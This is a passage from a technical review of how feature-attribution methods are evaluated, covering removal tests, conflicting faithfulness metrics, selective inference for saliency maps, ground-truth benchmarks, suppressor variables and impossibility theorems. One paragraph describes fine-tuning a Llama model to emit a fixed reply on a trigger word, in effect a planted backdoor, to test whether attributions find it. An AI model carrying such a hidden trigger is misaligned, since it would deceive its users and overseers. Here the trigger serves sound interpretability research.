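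Both results are correct, because fur is evidence for "dog" over "car" but not over "cat", while the snout is evidence for "dog" over both. The logit is still a poor quantity to test, because subtracting 4 × fur from every logit changes no prediction but does change the test's result. Removing fur would then raise the "dog" logit from 1 to 2, and the test would rank the snout first.

Probabilities don't have this defect, but they are insensitive when a model is very confident. If the logit for "dog" is 12 higher than that of its only rival, removing a feature that contributes 4 to this difference lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.999994 to 0.9997, which looks like no effect. Measuring the difference between the two logits avoids both problems but requires naming a foil.

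### Inputs the model has never seen

The score may drop because the model lost information it was using, or because the altered input is so strange that the model behaves erratically. If we delete "loved" from "The plot drags but I loved every minute", the classifier receives "The plot drags but I every minute", which is unlike any review it trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) is mainly about this problem. The mismatch is worse in images, where the network may treat a black patch as an object.

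This affects which explanations win. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tried standard ways of deleting and blurring pixels on several classifiers and found that the tests often failed to separate real attribution methods from randomly generated maps. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heat map that can beat leading methods on existing metrics. Møller and colleagues also measured how much the fill matters. These are insertion area minus deletion area for one of their classifiers, ConvNeXt:

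| Method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

Changing the fill from black to blur keeps the three methods in the same order but shrinks Ra-NEM's lead over RISE from 0.199 to 0.063. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026), which works on tumour images, accordingly treats such scores as conditional on the fill, the regions and the order of removal.

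ROAR (Remove and Retrain), an early remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But it is a different network from the one that the attributions explained. Suppose a review classifier relied on "great" and ignored "superb". If we delete "great" from every review and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "superb" and may be just as accurate, so a faithful explanation of the original would score poorly.

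Retraining also lets information about the class leak through the mask. Suppose a heat map always highlights the top left corner for cats and the bottom right for dogs. After deletion, the retrained network can learn to identify the class from the position of the gap instead of from the picture. This works like an encoding explanation, except that the missing features encode the class. ROAD (Remove and Debias; Rong and colleagues, 2022) makes the gaps harder to detect by filling each missing pixel from its neighbours with a little noise added, and it does not retrain the network. The 2025 survey shows that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion still ranked attribution methods differently.

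A newer approach is to train the model on inputs with missing parts, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore randomly masked tokens, so a removal test that uses masks gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This approach doesn't help with removal tests on an ordinary classifier.

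Another problem is that some tests on language models remove information from each token in proportion to its attribution score, so they remove more of the prompt for a method that gives high scores to many tokens than for one that gives high scores to a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected amount of information removed for each method. The corrected test also shows whether a method finds a small set of tokens that is enough for the output or a broad set that the output depends on.

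### When three tests pick three winners

Better fills would not make all the tests agree. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a model that has four features, each present or absent, and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations each put a different pair of features on top:

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
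|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The 12, 3, 2, 1 attribution has an infidelity of 0 because it consists of the erasure scores and infidelity here removes one feature at a time. It has the worst sufficiency because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only those two and lowers the score by 19, so the third explanation has the best comprehensiveness. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the example does not depend on strange behaviour.

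Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests might disagree. People may hold rival ideas of faithfulness, the tests may measure the same quantity imprecisely, or the general idea may leave open choices that differ between tests. They argue for the third. All the tests use the model's scores to judge whether an explanation is accurate. But highlighting a set of words leaves the claim about them unclear. It could mean that the answer depends on these words, which comprehensiveness checks, or that these words are enough for the answer, which sufficiency checks. More precise measurement would not settle which of the two someone meant, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

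Their test case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons listed in the notice with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the features. The official guidance on these notices gives an example that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A notice should also show people where they fell short. These are both reasons to choose a reference near the borderline, but the researchers' illustration used a profile well inside the approved range.

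The purpose of the notice does not determine every choice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

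Erasure would detect this case, but it would miss a penalty that applies if *either* factor is bad, because when both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place.

This account explains the disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well, but it explains less about the disagreement between black and blurred pixels. If a network mistakes a black square for an object, the result is an error regardless of the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this by saying that the choice of replacement for a missing feature may be part of the question or part of the measurement, depending on the setting.

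### Testing a region on the data that selected it

Using the same data to choose a question and to answer it is a related form of circularity, which statisticians call double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it back to the 1940s, long before attribution heat maps, and quotes Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

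Suppose we take 100 readings of pure noise and test whether the largest is higher than noise would explain. A single reading exceeds the usual 5 per cent threshold 5 per cent of the time, but the largest of 100 exceeds it 99.4 per cent of the time. A heat map can select a region in much the same way. If random noise in a brain scan makes one area look like a tumour, the network may highlight that area, and a test on the same scan will then find it unusual. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, point out that the usual remedy, testing on a second set of data, is not available because the map explains one particular input.

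Selective inference corrects for the selection instead. Rather than asking how often noise would produce a reading this high, it asks how often noise would do so among the cases where we would have picked the same region:

$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\big(|T| \geq |t_{\text{observed}}| \;\big|\; \text{the network selects the same region}\big)$$

Here $T$ measures how much the region differs from a reference. For example, suppose we test a reading only if it is more than 1 standard deviation above the average, as 15.9 per cent of noise readings are. A reading 1.645 standard deviations above the average has an ordinary p-value of 0.05. But of the noise readings we would test, 0.05/0.159, or about 32 per cent, are at least that high, so the selective p-value is 0.32. A reading 3 standard deviations above the average has a selective p-value of 0.0085, so a strong signal still passes.

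In a neural network, the hard part is finding which inputs would have led to the same region. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) solved this for many image classifiers by varying the image along a line on which only $T$ changes. Most parts of these networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like a linear function until the input crosses a boundary. A computer can therefore calculate exactly where along the line the highlighted region changes, and compare the observed $T$ only with values from the stretches where the region is the same as in the original image.

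They applied the test to brain scans, comparing each highlighted region with the same region in a healthy person's scan. For one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00, which would wrongly confirm the region, while the selective p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. Nishino and colleagues extended the method to graph neural networks, which take networks of connected points as input, and used it on recordings of brain activity from 28 sensors. On artificial data that contained only noise, the selective test gave false positives about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, while the ordinary test gave them more often. A simpler correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of regions the network could have selected, almost never gave false positives. But with 256 points that number is about $10^{122}$, so the correction also misses most real signals.

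Both studies assume that the noise is normally distributed with a spread that is known or can be estimated, although Nishino and colleagues found that moderate departures from this assumption did little harm. The method does not extend easily to graph transformers because some of their parts are not close to piecewise linear.

A small selective p-value is also not evidence that a heat map is faithful, because the test compares the region's contents with a reference and doesn't measure whether the network used them. If the map wrongly highlighted a real tumour that the network had ignored, the p-value would be small. A map that correctly highlighted a patch of noise the network relied on would usually get a large one.

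A network is a fixed function that gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so erasure's one-feature test does not suffer from the statistical form of double dipping. The drop it measures is the true drop, but calculating it a second time does not independently confirm the first result. Chance does matter when a test fills the gaps at random, as Ju and colleagues' replacement test did. If the same random fills are used to choose the top word and then measure its effect, luck inflates the result, but the researcher can easily draw new fills and run the model again.

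## What do tests with a known right answer, and proofs, show about attributions?

A test of attributions can avoid circularity if its designers fix the right answer before any method runs. They can write a model by hand, so that they know its formula, or train one on data with a planted clue. An early example for images was SMERF, a 2022 benchmark by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, which controlled how complicated the model's reasoning was and exposed significant limitations in existing methods.

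### Building the answer into the model

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial data with hand-built networks that each do one simple thing, like unit tests in programming. One network adds up its features with fixed weights, and every method tested did well on it. In another, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero does in a patient whose heart has stopped. Gradient times input always gives a feature with a value of zero a score of zero, and its average squared error on this network was 11.9, while integrated gradients had no error.

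A third network has features that add the same amount to every logit, so they cannot affect the probabilities and a good method should ignore them. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline, should pass this test, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, got an error score of 62.9. Captum applied a normalising step to the probabilities, although it was meant for the logits. With the step in the right place, the error was zero. Without a known answer, people might have taken the faulty attributions for a fact about the model.

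A known formula does not always settle how to divide credit among the features. For most of these tests, Lee and colleagues worked out the right answer by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and that choice brings back some of the circularity. When one feature sets the weight of another, gradient times input matched their answer exactly and Shapley values did not. This may not be an error in Shapley values, since they share credit between features that act together.

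Planting a clue in a language model gives a less clean test. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to give one fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which gave the fixed reply more reliably but was worse at everything else. They then measured the share of the attribution that fell on the trigger.

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
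|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Erasure suits this test because deleting the trigger stops the behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients does badly because it averages over points between two tokens, where no real token exists. The low scores in the middle column are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning makes a behaviour likely but, unlike a formula, does not determine the mechanism, so the ordinary version may really have been responding to other words too.

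Grammar is another source of right answers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides real sentences annotated for subject-verb agreement. The annotations mark the word that should determine the verb's form, but a model may get the verb right in some other way.

Researchers have also built benchmarks for attributions to a network's internal parts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of finding a circuit, the components and connections that matter most for a task, on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best. Researchers usually score a circuit by keeping it, replacing the signals from the rest of the network, and checking how close the output stays to the original.

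Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested that score on ten small models whose mechanisms are known. They swapped some parts of each true circuit for others, keeping its size the same, and checked whether the true or altered circuit better reproduced the intact model's answers on new prompts. On one task, when zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, the score favoured the worse circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons. The worse circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When signals from other prompts replaced the outside signals, the score favoured the worse circuit in only 1 per cent of comparisons. The check on new prompts also uses signals from other prompts as replacements, so some of that agreement is built in. Still, the choice of replacement can decide which circuit scores better, as it can with pixels,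 and an unknown mechanism can't explain the result here.

### The watermark study

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark when they applied it to a classifier that told horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so the heat map seemed to show that the classifier was taking a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

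They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, a translucent logo covered part of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the answer. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the logo, which made it useless as a clue. The third version had no logos. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The scores below are the percentage chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 50.

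| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures lost 13 points when the logo was no longer a clue, so they had clearly relied on it, unlike the networks trained on balanced pictures.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on the same test pictures with and without the logo, and divided the average importance inside the logo's area by the average over the whole picture. Without the logo, the ratio was about 1. With it, the ratio was about 2, whichever version the network had trained on. The table gives the share of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains, for the confounded and balanced networks. The last column is for a repeat of the experiment in which high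 numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones.

| Method | Explained by the logo's presence | Explained by whether it was a clue in training | Did the logo still raise the ratio with the numbers reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% | yes |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% | no, it lowered it |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% | no, it lowered it |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% | no, it lowered it |
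| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% | yes |

Reversing the numbers does not change the picture, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet three of the methods gave the logo less importance than they gave the same area without it, which suggests that their scores depended largely on the size of the pixel values. The other two methods behaved more like edge detectors.

Another experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, half the animal pictures were darkened and half the vehicle pictures were brightened. The scores of networks trained on this version fell from 97 to 64 when brightness no longer went with the class. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to altered brightness only in the confounded networks, as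 it should.

This is strong evidence against reading a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, but weaker evidence for Clark and colleagues' broader conclusion that attributions are largely independent of the model. Networks that had never seen a logo did worse on pictures that had one, so a high score for the logo may be faithful to those networks. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which removed a difference between the networks. The logo should count towards "dog" in a confounded network but have no consistent direction in a balanced one. They used one type of network, ran each method on its default settings, and did not control what information the animals themselves carried.

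Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background was a clue to the shape, the share of attribution that fell on the shape dropped from about 95 to about 50 per cent for a convolutional network. This drop doesn't clearly contradict the study, because the test pictures changed along with the training pictures and either change could have caused it. Clark and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by explaining the same test pictures for every network.

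### Features that help without being informative

Using the logo might improve a balanced network's predictions. If the logo covers part of a cat, the network can detect the cat better by estimating what the logo added to the image and subtracting it. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor. It isn't associated with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from a feature that is.

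Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two features. Suppose that $z$ is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for everyone else. A sensor's reading picks up $z$ plus some electrical interference $\eta$, and another sensor picks up only the interference:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The best model subtracts one from the other:

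$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model that subtracts the interference from the reading is right every time, while a model that used the interference alone could do no better than guess. For a patient with the disease and interference of 3, the reading is 4. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all give 4 to the reading and −3 to the interference. Someone who knew only these scores would conclude that interference is evidence against the disease. If the second sensor recorded the interference at a third of its strength, the best model would give that sensor's value a weight of −3, three times the size of the reading's weight.

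Other methods do little better. LIME's linear approximation recovers the same weights. The nearest counterfactual for this patient sets both features to 3.5, which increases the interference. Removal tests have the same flaw. If the interference is −3, the features are −2 and −3, and deleting the interference changes a correct answer of 1 to −2, so an explanation that credits the interference scores better on the test. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the problem in simulations, with methods that included SHAP and LRP.

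Wilming and colleagues found a few methods that give the interference a score of exactly zero. One, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output is $z$, which varies with the reading but not with the interference, so the reading gets 1 and the interference gets 0. The other methods that give the interference zero also use the statistics of the data.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the best model could again have weights of 1 and −1 on different data. In these data, both features are independent clues, and the disease raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by the same amount. A method that uses only the model and one input must give that input the same scores in both cases, although $x_2$ carries information about the disease in one and none in the other.

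They conclude that popular methods cannot show which features carry information about the outcome, so a high score does not justify suspecting a shortcut, announcing a new biomarker or treating a patient's symptom. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age could then wrongly infer that older people are at higher risk.

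Haufe and colleagues also accuse the field of circularity. They argue that a method defined only by its algorithm defines the problem it solves, so its answer cannot be wrong. Their example is LIME, whose inventors never said what the correct features would be.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that it is hard to say how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application. The simple example is a best case for Pattern, and Haufe and colleagues cite later extensions to nonlinear models.

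### Describing the model, not the data

One reply is that an attribution describes the model, not the data. The model multiplies the interference by −1, so changing the interference would change the output, and a score of −3 accurately describes what the model did with it. Faithfulness concerns only what the model does, as Sarpong and Commey also hold, so it does not require a feature to be informative. By this standard, Pattern's score of 0 is misleading because the model depends on the feature.

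The reply is correct about faithfulness. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but object that people want to know more than that. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may treat sex as a sign of ability, or may use it to remove a bias from another feature, such as a test score. The model uses sex in both cases, but an auditor needs to know which case applies.

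"What the model does with a feature" is also ambiguous here. If electrical interference in the room rises, both sensors pick it up and the output stays the same. The output changes only if somebody alters one sensor's reading but not the other. The scores of 4 and −3 describe this second kind of change, which may never happen outside a computer.

The reply does not justify the heat maps in the watermark study, either. The confounded and balanced networks behaved very differently on the same pictures, so accurate descriptions of them should have differed too.

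### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

If attributions describe the model, we might expect them to predict how its output would change if a feature changed, and users often read them this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that, for a large family of methods, such inferences can be no better than guesses.

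The family contains every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

If a model has one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0, then by completeness the feature's score must be $f(1) - f(0)$. Each of the three models below joins its values in the table with straight lines and continues in the same direction past 1.

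| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 | Complete score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | output rises | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | output falls | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change | 1 | 0 |

All three get a score of 1, so we can't tell from the score what a small increase would do. The score can also change when behavior around the input stays the same. For example, if we change model A only near the baseline, so that $f(0)$ is 1, its score drops to 0. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because we can build a model as a sum in which A, B or C is one feature's part.

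The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must put some weight on values outside the range the question is about. In the example, that means asking about changes too small to reach 0. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

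Under these assumptions, take any two different ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule that chooses between them from the feature's score. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right about the worst-case rising model, and sensitivity its chance of being right about the worst-case falling one. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

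Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and always answering "falling" gives 0 and 1. Every rule is stuck at or below that trade-off.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They tried to predict from the attributions whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

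The theorem does not apply to every method and question. If the model is linear, all the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients answer questions about sufficiently small changes, as the table shows. Where a function has gone flat, a gradient of zero correctly indicates that a slight increase would not matter, though Sundararajan and colleagues treated it as a defect. The complete score of 1 compares the input with the baseline. Erasure is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but it measures only the effect of moving a feature all the way to its reference value.

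Adding a foil does not solve this problem, because the difference between two logits is itself a function of the input. A contrastive version of integrated gradients or SHAP still has the problem whenever that function can take the shapes of A, B and C. It may correctly identify which words favoured "greyhound" over "whippet" compared with a blank, but still not show which way a small edit would push the model.

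The dependable alternative is to change the feature and run the model. A counterfactual explanation does this once, so its claim about that edit is true by construction. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough random trials can answer the broader question of whether a feature matters anywhere nearby, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changes of 5 per cent in ten watermark pixels could move an output by more than 1 per cent. The test would detect a sensitive model over 90 per cent of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach is better for testing a specific suspicion about a few pixels than for mapping a whole picture.
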